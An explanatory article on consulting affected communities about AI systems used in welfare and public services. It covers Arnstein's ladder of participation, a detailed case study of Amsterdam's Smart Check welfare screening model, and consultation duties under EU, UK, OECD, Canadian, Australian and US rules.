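# Consulting affected communities about AI systems

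## What consultation with affected people is meant to do

Consulting affected communities about an AI system means asking people who will be affected by its outputs or errors what they know and what worries them, before or while an organisation uses the system. Governments, international bodies and campaign groups recommend this, especially for systems that affect people who are poor, disabled or otherwise easily harmed and who rarely have a say in how such systems work. Strictly speaking, *consultation* leaves the decision with the organisation that asks. *Engagement* is a broader term that covers everything from publishing a notice to letting a community take charge.

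A project team might need to ask affected people for their views because those people may not know that an AI system is involved. In the UK, people who claim Universal Credit, the main payment for those on a low income or out of work, can request an advance if they cannot cover their bills before the first payment arrives. A machine-learning model at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. If the estimate is high, an employee reviews the request and decides whether to pay. According to the public record of the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee sees no risk score and does not know that the model picked out the request. The claimant probably does not know either. The department's privacy policy mentions artificial intelligence as one way of processing claimants' data, but a person short of money for food has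 little reason to read it.

The department provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared how often the model flagged requests from each group with how often employees then refused them. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but employees refused the two groups' flagged requests at equivalent rates. The model flagged some age groups more often and less accurately. The department saw minimal concern of discrimination and decided to retrain the model and keep it running. Age was the only legally protected trait it could test, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have "effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service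 World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

Better data would fill some of these gaps, but rates by group do not explain why an honest request looks odd. In Denmark, an algorithm named Really Single helps the authorities choose which benefit claimants to investigate for fraud. Amnesty International UK warned that it could flag married people who live apart because of a disability, older couples with separate homes, and multigenerational migrant households. Amnesty was describing a risk, not counting wrong decisions. Couples like these could easily explain why they live apart, but a developer looking at two addresses and a marriage record may not realise that they have a good reason.

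### Whose knowledge, and of what

Most guidance uses the term *stakeholders*. An international engineering standard, quoted in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025), applies it to any individual or organisation "having a right, share, claim, or interest in a system". That includes the engineers, the legal department and the auditor as well as the woman asking for an advance. An *affected person* is anyone on whom the system's outputs or errors fall, whether or not they use it. The distinction matters to anyone checking a consultation because an organisation can hold many stakeholder meetings without including a single affected person. Commercial priorities encourage this. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them, and found that customer value, legal compliance and similar business priorities drove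 most of the stakeholder involvement the practitioners reported.

*Lived experience is* the knowledge a person gains from being in the situation the system deals with, such as claiming benefits. A *marginalised group* is one whose social position makes its members more likely to be harmed and less likely to be heard. A well-off customer whose card is blocked by a bank's fraud model is affected without being marginalised. A caseworker who has spent twenty years with claimants but has never claimed benefits doesn't have lived experience of claiming.

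Some impacts are worth asking about even though the project team has already listed them. An *unforeseen impact* is one that was not on the team's list when the consultation began. Delay is a known impact of the advances model. The department found that, among flagged requests that an employee went on to approve, the median took one day longer. Suppose nobody there had thought about what a claimant with an empty electricity meter does during that day, and a claimant told them. That would be an unforeseen impact, even if every claimant in the country could have named it. A team can show that a consultation found something new only if it wrote its list down first.

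People also need to know enough to answer the questions they are asked. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) defines an informed stakeholder as someone with enough information and understanding to decide about their own participation. A claimant who has never heard of the model does not yet meet this definition.

### Arnstein's ladder: who holds the decision

Organisations call very different arrangements "engagement", and the usual tool for telling them apart comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, ranked forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the end product. She called the bottom two rungs "nonparticipation", the next three "tokenism" and the top three "citizen power". Many of her cases came from Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down urban neighbourhoods, where she had been chief adviser on citizen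 participation.

| Rung | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials seat people on rubber-stamp committees to win their support | The organisation |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat people's grievances as a fault in the people | The organisation |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way, often late | The organisation |
| 4. Consultation | Officials collect opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings | The organisation, which may ignore them |
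| 5. Placation | A few citizens advise or hold minority seats | The organisation, which judges the advice |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides negotiate, under rules neither can change alone | Both |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats, or a veto | Mainly citizens |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens govern and manage the programme | Citizens |

DWP's public record of the advances model is a limited example of informing. Anyone can read it, but the department has withheld the entries on how often it uses the model, the model's architecture and the data behind it. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) notes that Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of their algorithms that also provide a channel for feedback. That channel takes them a step towards consultation.

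Detroit's Project Green Light, a police surveillance programme, reached the consultation rung. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) compared official records with what community organisations had put on the record, and found a formal, fully documented participation process that changed nothing. An example of placation would be a benefits agency giving two claimants seats on a twelve-member AI ethics board.

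Oakland, California, came closer to partnership by passing an ordinance that gives residents a part in decisions about buying surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena count it among the strongest legal mechanisms of its kind in the United States, but it has an exception for "exigent circumstances". The campaigners who had organised for the ordinance saw at once that officials could use the exception to bypass its other rules. That is a serious defect by Arnstein's standard, since neither side in a partnership can change the ground rules alone.

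The clearest examples on the upper rungs concern data. Mushkani points to Indigenous language technologies in which the community has authority over how others may license and use its data, which is delegated power over one part of a system. *Terms of Care* (2026) explored a related idea with three disability organisations, data licences that communities draw up themselves. The study did not follow the licences over time, so it does not show whether platforms would adopt them. For citizen control, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) mentions collectives of African language-technology researchers and of queer AI researchers who design and evaluate systems around their own communities' needs.

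Most practice is lower on the ladder. Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI, and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects asked people for input on particular details but left the key design decisions to the researchers. *The Right to AI* (2025) likewise places traditional AI practice no higher than informing or consultation. Mushkani's atlas of 131 projects probably doesn't contradict this, even though community-led and co-designed projects are prominent in it. Mushkani included only projects whose public documents showed some way for people to influence decisions, which excludes much of the bottom of the ladder.

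Arnstein called her scheme a simplification. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. A more practical limit is that a rung doesn't show how big the decision is. An agency could give claimants complete control over the wording of a letter but no say in whether to score them. Delgado and colleagues are therefore right to ask separately what is "on the table". Power can also stay with researchers after people have spoken. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) observes that when researchers poll people and add up their preferences, the researchers still choose how to turn those preferences into a design.

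### Finding harms and gaining acceptance

Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations to learn why they recommend involving stakeholders. Among the benefits they found were better anticipation of risks and, listed separately, greater understanding and trust. The Alan Turing Institute's *Engage Inclusively*, a training page from Britain's national institute for AI, makes both promises. Participants' lived experience can "fill gaps" in what a team knows, and engagement can strengthen a project's legitimacy and its *social licence*, meaning a community's continuing informal acceptance, which it can withdraw. (Delgado and colleagues record a further argument, that including people is simply the right thing to do. Evidence about harms or trust does not touch that one.)

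In an early example from Denver, consultation exposed a mistake by Model Cities planners, who had assumed that residents overcharged by local shopkeepers "badly needed consumer education". Residents answered that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only place in the neighbourhood to cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents agreed to drop the education programme and create credit institutions instead. Arnstein classes this as consultation, a rung on her ladder of participation that she counts as tokenism. Even a low rung can therefore reveal what planners have missed, but it doesn't ensure that they will act on it, as the Denver planners happened to be willing to do.

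A process can also soothe people without protecting them. Arnstein describes a father in Pennsylvania who took his seriously ill baby to a hospital emergency clinic, where a young doctor told him to go home and feed the baby sugar water. The baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local community action agency, its board invited him to child-care sessions for parents and promised that someone would telephone the hospital's director, but it did not investigate the hospital. The response may have comforted him, but it did not help establish how to prevent another such death. Pandey and Saxena see a similar danger in public-sector AI, where an agency can truthfully say that it consulted a community and so present harm as something the community consented to. Critics call it *participation washing* when an organization presents engagement that could change nothing as a real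 say.

Trust can also fail when investigators find no harm. The campaign group Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People spent three years finding out how a DWP algorithm that scores benefit claims works. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers receive a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases without seeing the scores, and that the group could not prove the algorithm decides any claim. Foxglove still suspected that other DWP algorithms unfairly disadvantaged disabled people, and it thought the department should have published the facts before introducing this one.

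Private assurances do little to help claimants. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined classified information about the advances model and was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in it, according to IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). That judgement may be sound, but claimants cannot check it. Official statements can leave them just as unsure. In October 2026 the department said it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, in an answer published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). A month later it was testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a review of a claim's accuracy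 is not a fraud investigation, but someone who has just received a review letter may not find the distinction reassuring.

The two aims also lead to different choices about whom to consult and when. A team that wants to find harms has good reason to seek out the people most likely to object, and to do so early, while a team that mainly wants acceptance will be tempted to consult them late or not at all.

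The founders of participatory design had a different aim, which was to gain power for the people affected. In Scandinavia, researchers and trade unions worked together on the technologies that governed workers' jobs, and the UTOPIA project produced a legal agreement backed by union authority. Arnstein wrote during US urban renewal and the civil rights movement. Residents had won a significant share of power in only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities, and in all but one of those they won it through angry demands. Orlando Fals-Borda developed participatory action research in Colombia, where people studied their own situation as co-investigators, in opposition to research that extracted knowledge from them. The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire wanted participation to transform how people understood their condition rather than collect their preferences. Pandey and Saxena, who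 trace these origins, argue that North American researchers in human–computer interaction later turned a political project into a design method and largely lost the idea that a community needs authority independent of the institution consulting it.

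## One consultation from start to finish: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a machine-learning model to select welfare applications for closer investigation. The city showed its plan to an advisory council that included benefit recipients. The council told the city to stop, but the city continued for another twenty months before stopping. Officials gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them, so outsiders can compare the council's warnings with what happened.

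### The plan and its approval

A caseworker reads every welfare application in Amsterdam and can refer suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the main account from a joint investigation by three newsrooms. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the initial screening from caseworkers, flag fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the applications it flagged. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

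People who receive too much benefit have to pay it back, which creates debts. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. Officials were also thinking of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the state wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The pilot version did not use gender, nationality or age, and its designers tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions staff can trace to individual characteristics. Smart Check marked applications that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating.

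The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, whose university lab the city consulted, saw a danger that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes other weaknesses. The city admitted that its label "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, but caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the beneficiary population, so the model learned from a group with a far higher share of problem cases than the population it would screen.

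The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The commission advises the city executive on personal data, algorithms and digital rights, under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Reglement van de Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam* (2021). All three had relevant expertise, but none represented people who claim welfare.

### What the Participation Council was asked

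The Participation Council did represent claimants. It had up to 15 members, some of them benefit recipients and others *proxy representatives*, who speak for claimants without being claimants themselves. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after design work began. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, they explained the model's purpose, its data and variables, the bias analysis done so far and how the work of assessing applications would change. Members asked questions, discussed the answers and took time to deliberate before giving formal advice.

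Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, told the journalists that members wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" They were still not persuaded after two more meetings. In March 2022 the Council advised the city to discontinue the experiment and took no further part in it.

Its advice contained three objections. Using year of birth, among other variables, as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. Processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate. And the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

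In response to the first objection, the developers removed age and other variables that could lead to discrimination, and used fewer variables overall. The city says it also took more care to demonstrate responsible use of personal data. Its team had found it hard to explain the model in understandable terms, but doing so helped, since Council members could hardly have objected to year of birth without knowing that the model used it. It is less clear whether the members told the team anything new. The city was already checking for bias, so it had foreseen the risk of discrimination in general, but the team had evidently considered year of birth acceptable until the Council objected.

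Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Council would ever have supported Smart Check. He said there was "too much emotion in that group" and that members feared another scandal. Some of them may well have been impossible to persuade, but their letter also contained an argument that anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

### The proportionality argument

The Council wrote that only around 3% of welfare applications are fraudulent. When fraud is that rare, even a fairly accurate screen will mostly flag people who have done nothing wrong.

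Suppose the city screens 1,600 applications, about as many as the later pilot processed. At a fraud rate of 3%, 48 are fraudulent and 1,552 are honest. Suppose also that the screen flags 80% of the fraudulent applications (its *sensitivity*) and passes 90% of the honest ones (its *specificity*). These accuracy figures are invented for illustration, not measurements of Smart Check.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
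|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38 | 155 | 193 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 1,397 | 1,407 |
| Total | 48 | 1,552 | 1,600 |

Four out of five flagged applicants are honest. Even if the screen caught every fraudulent application, it would still flag the same 155 honest applicants. To flag no more honest people than fraudulent ones, it would have to clear about 97.5% of honest applicants.

The same figures also show why the city was interested. Investigators who chose 193 applications at random would find about six fraudulent ones, compared with 38 using the screen. Whether that gain justifies investigating 155 honest people depends on what an investigation does to them, and benefit recipients are well placed to describe that.

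However, the 3% figure makes the case look stronger than it was. Smart Check looked for applications worth investigating, which include honest mistakes that could later leave someone in debt, and these applications are presumably more common than fraud. In Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model, 60% of the flags on Dutch applicants and 67% of those on non-Dutch applicants were correct. But the published error rates imply that about half of the applications in that data deserved investigation. The same model would have been wrong more often among ordinary applicants, because far fewer of their applications deserved it.

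A more accurate model would not have fully answered the Council's objection, because the city would still have had to score every applicant to find the few applications that needed checking. The city used the word "proportionality" for a different comparison, which it could at least test. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, argues that the model could judge better than staff which applications needed checking, so fewer people would face unnecessary investigation.

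### Testing and reweighting

In May 2022, two months after the Council's advice, the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. To check for bias, the city had to define fair treatment, and Lighthouse's figures for the first model show how much the result depended on that definition.

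| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly across groups, which is a defensible choice but one based on values as much as statistics.

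By the city's measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Neither nationality nor gender was among the 15 characteristics. A model can pick up such differences from other information that varies between groups, so removing the variables the Council had objected to could not have been enough to prevent discrimination.

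The analysts also measured bias in the caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the model's learned link between non-Western applicants and errors, and the two groups' shares of wrongful flags became almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

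The team did not try to correct the difference between men and women. Lighthouse found that reweighting also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, and the gap between nationality groups in the share of flags that were wrong. Some such trade-off is unavoidable when groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal results for migrants overall could still hide discrimination against migrant women, or against those in certain postcodes. He thought the idea was wrong whatever the tests showed.

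### The pilot, in two accounts

The city went ahead with the pilot in spring 2023. City councillors heard about it only in March, the month officials had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the council was "being informed" and had no vote on a system the city had spent years developing.

Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), a legal analysis that draws on the city's final evaluation. (Fatma Çapkurt is vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, which had approved the project.) An employee reviewed each flagged application using a six-question checklist before deciding whether to send it to an enforcement specialist, and another official made the final decision on the benefit. The application form told people about the algorithm and let them opt out,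 but nobody did. This is weak evidence that they approved, since someone applying for money to live on may not want to look as if they have something to hide. Çapkurt could not establish whether the city told applicants why the system had flagged them.

The city and the journalists disagree about how well the model performed. The city reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. According to Çapkurt, the city's final evaluation also found that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process.

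The journalists found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and barely changed the likelihood of finding a real problem. They also found that the bias had returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch applicants. Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, a disparity the city had not examined.

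A side-by-side trial might have settled how the model performed against manual screening. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced manual screening during the pilot, which would leave only older figures for comparison, but Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model. The city's own figures support the journalists on one point. The model flagged 26% of applications, while caseworkers had flagged around 7% of beneficiaries, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of flagging fewer people. The comparison is rough, because the 7% refers to a different population and staff checked the 408 flagged applications again before sending anyone to an enforcement specialist. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, as one might expect of a model trained on so many problem cases, and that raising it would have been easy.

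The city had no such simple explanation for the bias. Dividing the 408 flagged applications by sex and outcome leaves fairly small groups, which may be one reason the city called its result inconclusive. Still, the city had promised to prevent discrimination and could not show that it had done so.

The accounts also differ on dates. According to the city and Çapkurt, the pilot ran from April to August 2023. The Algorithm Register gives April to July, and Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis gives June to August. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in autumn 2024, but the technical analysis and the city both give November 2023.

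### Back to the caseworkers

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended ending the use of Smart Check. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He explained in a letter the following January that bias could not be excluded "with certainty". After a presentation of the evaluation and a technical session, councillors agreed on 17 April 2024 not to extend the pilot or develop the model further. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

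De Koning and others on the project wanted perhaps another twelve months of testing. They could point out that stopping did not remove bias, since applications went back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model had wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Çapkurt makes a related point about the alderman's reasoning, arguing that because no one can ever exclude bias with certainty, the question is how much is acceptable and how to reduce it.

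This is a good argument against demanding perfection from a model while demanding nothing from the people it would replace. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times. Councillors had also submitted a motion asking how staff avoid bias when they handle benefit applications, which Gemeente Amsterdam answered in a letter. If the city does nothing about bias among its caseworkers, rejecting the model protects applicants only from whatever harm the model would have added.

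It is less convincing as an answer to the Participation Council. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the existing system, she replied that the Council had always said it was there. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for documents and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Applicants may also find a score harder to challenge than a caseworker's judgement. Henk Kroon, who helps claimants at a welfare union, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls".

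### What the consultation changed

The Council's members asked for the experiment to end, but the city treated their objections as problems to fix in the model. It changed the model's variables in response to their advice and continued. Because the Council had no power to veto the project, this consultation counts as placation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation.

The city's own account gives citizen participation more credit, calling it "crucial" to the development phase and linking the project's end to city councillors' concerns, which "reflected those of the Participatieraad" (the Participation Council). The concerns were similar, and the Participation Council's early opposition may have made the project harder to defend. But the alderman stopped it twenty months later, after a disappointing pilot and a critical recommendation from an expert, and he cited the unresolved question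 of bias. If the pilot had produced good results, the city would probably have kept the model, even though the Participation Council's objections to scoring every applicant and to the lack of democratic control would have been just as valid.

It did not help that the Council first saw Smart Check after the city had already spent two years on it. This fits a wider pattern in Amsterdam. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) reports that evaluations there found participation often came late and served mainly to consult people or to legitimise policy.

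Councillors abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, before they confirmed the end of Smart Check. The city executive had proposed abolishing it about two weeks after the alderman's announcement. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), the municipal government, cited an evaluation which found that the participation system was not working properly. Its explanation does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the two decisions were connected. A new advisory council has since taken over. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) allows it up to twelve members, at least six of whom must be clients or representatives of client organisations. This rule alone does not guarantee a seat for anyone who claims welfare, because representatives could fill all six places.

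## What laws and official guidance require

The strongest duties to consult people about AI systems often come from rules that were not written specifically for AI, such as welfare law, data protection law and court rulings on fair administration. For example, the Dutch Participation Act requires municipalities to set rules for involving benefit recipients or their representatives in how they carry out the act, which is why Amsterdam's Participation Council had a role. Under rules written for AI, organizations are mostly encouraged to consult people or asked whether they did.

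### The EU AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It applies only to uses the Act lists as high-risk, except critical infrastructure.

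Under the current text, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harm they risk, how humans will oversee the system, and what happens if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then sends the results to a national regulator, the market surveillance authority. Nothing on this list requires the deployer to consult affected people.

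Consultation appears only in recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate". A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot create a duty. Even a deployer that follows recital 96 might consult only people who speak on behalf of those affected.

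The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have required deployers, other than small firms, to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and to allow six weeks for responses. The final Act left this out, which makes it hard to argue that Article 27 implies a duty to consult.

Article 27 applies from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, and some compliance advice still gives it. Compliance Kit's *FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, for example, wrongly states that the 2026 "omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act, did not affect the date. The omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 27 is in Section 3. The omnibus's later date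 of 2 August 2028 is for AI in regulated products, which Article 27 does not cover.

If an organisation already uses a system when the rules start, the Act generally applies only if the system's design later changes significantly. Such systems must still comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. It is not obvious how this works for Article 27, because the article ties the assessment to a system's first use, which for these systems will be years in the past. A cautious authority would do the assessment by 2030 anyway. In a joint analysis, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine campaign groups warn that the delay gives companies a reason to put systems on the market before the deadline.

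The European Commission published a draft of the official template for the assessment on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers must use the template once it is final. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation on it. The two-month online survey lets anyone comment, but it suits organisations with policy staff much better than people who claim benefits. The draft follows the structure of Article 27's list, so respondents who want deployers to report whom they consulted would do well to ask for that.

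Meanwhile, deployers can draw on unofficial methods. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* divides the work into five phases and is written mainly for public authorities. *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory version, because recital 96 suggests involving stakeholders but there is no official guidance on how to do it. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) also covers participation, but is written for EU-funded researchers. A notice inside that document states that it is not official EU guidance, but it is easy to mistake for the Article 27 template because the European Commission hosts it.

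### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. Under Article 35(9), the organisation must, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people whose data it will process, or of their representatives. It may limit this consultation to protect commercial or public interests or the security of the processing.

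"Where appropriate" gives organisations wide discretion, but European data protection authorities narrowed it in guidelines they adopted in 2017. An organisation that decides not to consult people should record why, for instance because consulting them would be disproportionate or would reveal confidential business plans. If it consults people and then goes against their views, it should record its reasons for that too. Anyone reviewing a consultation can therefore ask for these records, but may not get them, because the law does not require organisations to publish these assessments, and ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) notes that in practice they do not.

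The duty also covers fewer people than the term *affected person* does. If a claimant borrows money from her sister while a payment is delayed, the system affects the sister too, but the agency may hold no data about the sister.

Under the omnibus, a deployer may now fill in parts of its fundamental rights assessment by referring to its data protection assessment. EDRi fears that deployers will use this as a shortcut and overlook harms unrelated to personal data. The concern is reasonable, although the data protection assessment has the stricter consultation requirements. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines both assessments in one form, puts the heading "Opinion of data subjects" in the data protection half.

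### International guidance

HUDERIA is a method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024. Like recital 96, it is not binding, so governments and companies may use, adapt or ignore it. One of its four main elements is a stakeholder engagement process, in which the team doing the assessment works out who may be affected, reflects on how its own background limits what it sees, and chooses suitable objectives and methods for engaging those people. The guidance on this process is far more detailed than recital 96.

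The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026. It is voluntary and addresses companies, including those that supply data or money to AI developers and those that only use AI. Under the guidance, engagement should be two-way, in good faith and responsive to people's views. Companies should give people timely, truthful and complete information and a chance to comment before major decisions that may affect them. They should also make special efforts to reach those most vulnerable to harm.

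The OECD acknowledges that a very large company may have hundreds of AI systems and be unable to engage people at several stages of each one. The company may have to consult at a more general level and apply the lessons to individual products, keeping product-specific engagement for certain high-risk uses. A benefit-eligibility tool would presumably be one of those uses.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, welcomed the emphasis on engagement at every step but criticised the guidance for failing to address governments as users of AI. Under the guidance, companies may need to engage with people affected by government services that use AI. In welfare systems, a company that sells a benefits tool should therefore listen to claimants, but the guidance does not cover the agency that buys it.

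### Australia, Canada and the United States

Australia's updated policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect on 15 December 2025. It binds most federal agencies, with exceptions for defence and intelligence, and phases in a requirement to assess the impact of higher-stakes uses. In the accompanying impact assessment tool, officials must state whether the agency has consulted the groups that the system may significantly affect, throughout the system's life. Reviewers of the assessment can see if the answer is "no", but the tool does not itself require consultation, and the agency need not publish the answer.

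Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also relies on a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Federal departments must complete it before an automated system helps make administrative decisions, and they must publish the results. The directive requires departments to consult their own lawyers from the concept stage. It has no equally firm rule about consulting the people those decisions are about. The questionnaire covers them in its section on external stakeholders.

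A department's answers to those questions earn points towards a mitigation score. If the department reaches 80% of the maximum, the tool takes 15% off the system's raw impact score, which can move it to a lower impact level with fewer safeguards. The points depend on whether the department consulted people, not on what they said, so it could hear serious objections and still receive the points.

The United States briefly had the clearest duty to consult. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which required federal agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about AI that affected people's rights, and to use the feedback in their decisions. If consulting the individuals concerned was impractical, as in a fraud investigation, an agency could consult a representative group. If the feedback showed that a system would do more harm than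 good, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply. On 3 April 2025 a new administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, so the duty was in full effect for about four months. The new memorandum keeps a weaker duty for "high-impact" AI, requiring agencies to seek feedback from end users and the public where appropriate. It no longer singles out affected or underserved communities. The end user of a benefits tool may well be the caseworker, so an agency could gather feedback without hearing from any claimants.

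### The UK's equality duty and the Gunning principles

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities in Great Britain to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty covers characteristics such as disability, race, sex and age, but not poverty.

The duty requires an authority to take reasonable steps to find out about effects it does not yet know of, though it does not mention consultation. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, whose face the force's live facial recognition cameras had probably scanned. The police had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. Its manufacturer had kept details of the training data confidential, but the court held that this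 did not excuse the police from their duty. Asking the people concerned is one obvious way to find out about such effects, though good test data might also satisfy a court. Wales goes further than England by requiring its public bodies to involve people who represent protected groups when they assess a policy's impact.

English law has no general duty to consult. One arises when a statute requires consultation, when an authority has promised it or has an established practice of it, or in rare cases when failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. But an authority that does consult must do it properly, even if it had no obligation to start. The tests come from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, and lawyers call them the Gunning principles:

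1. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
3. It must allow adequate time.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides.

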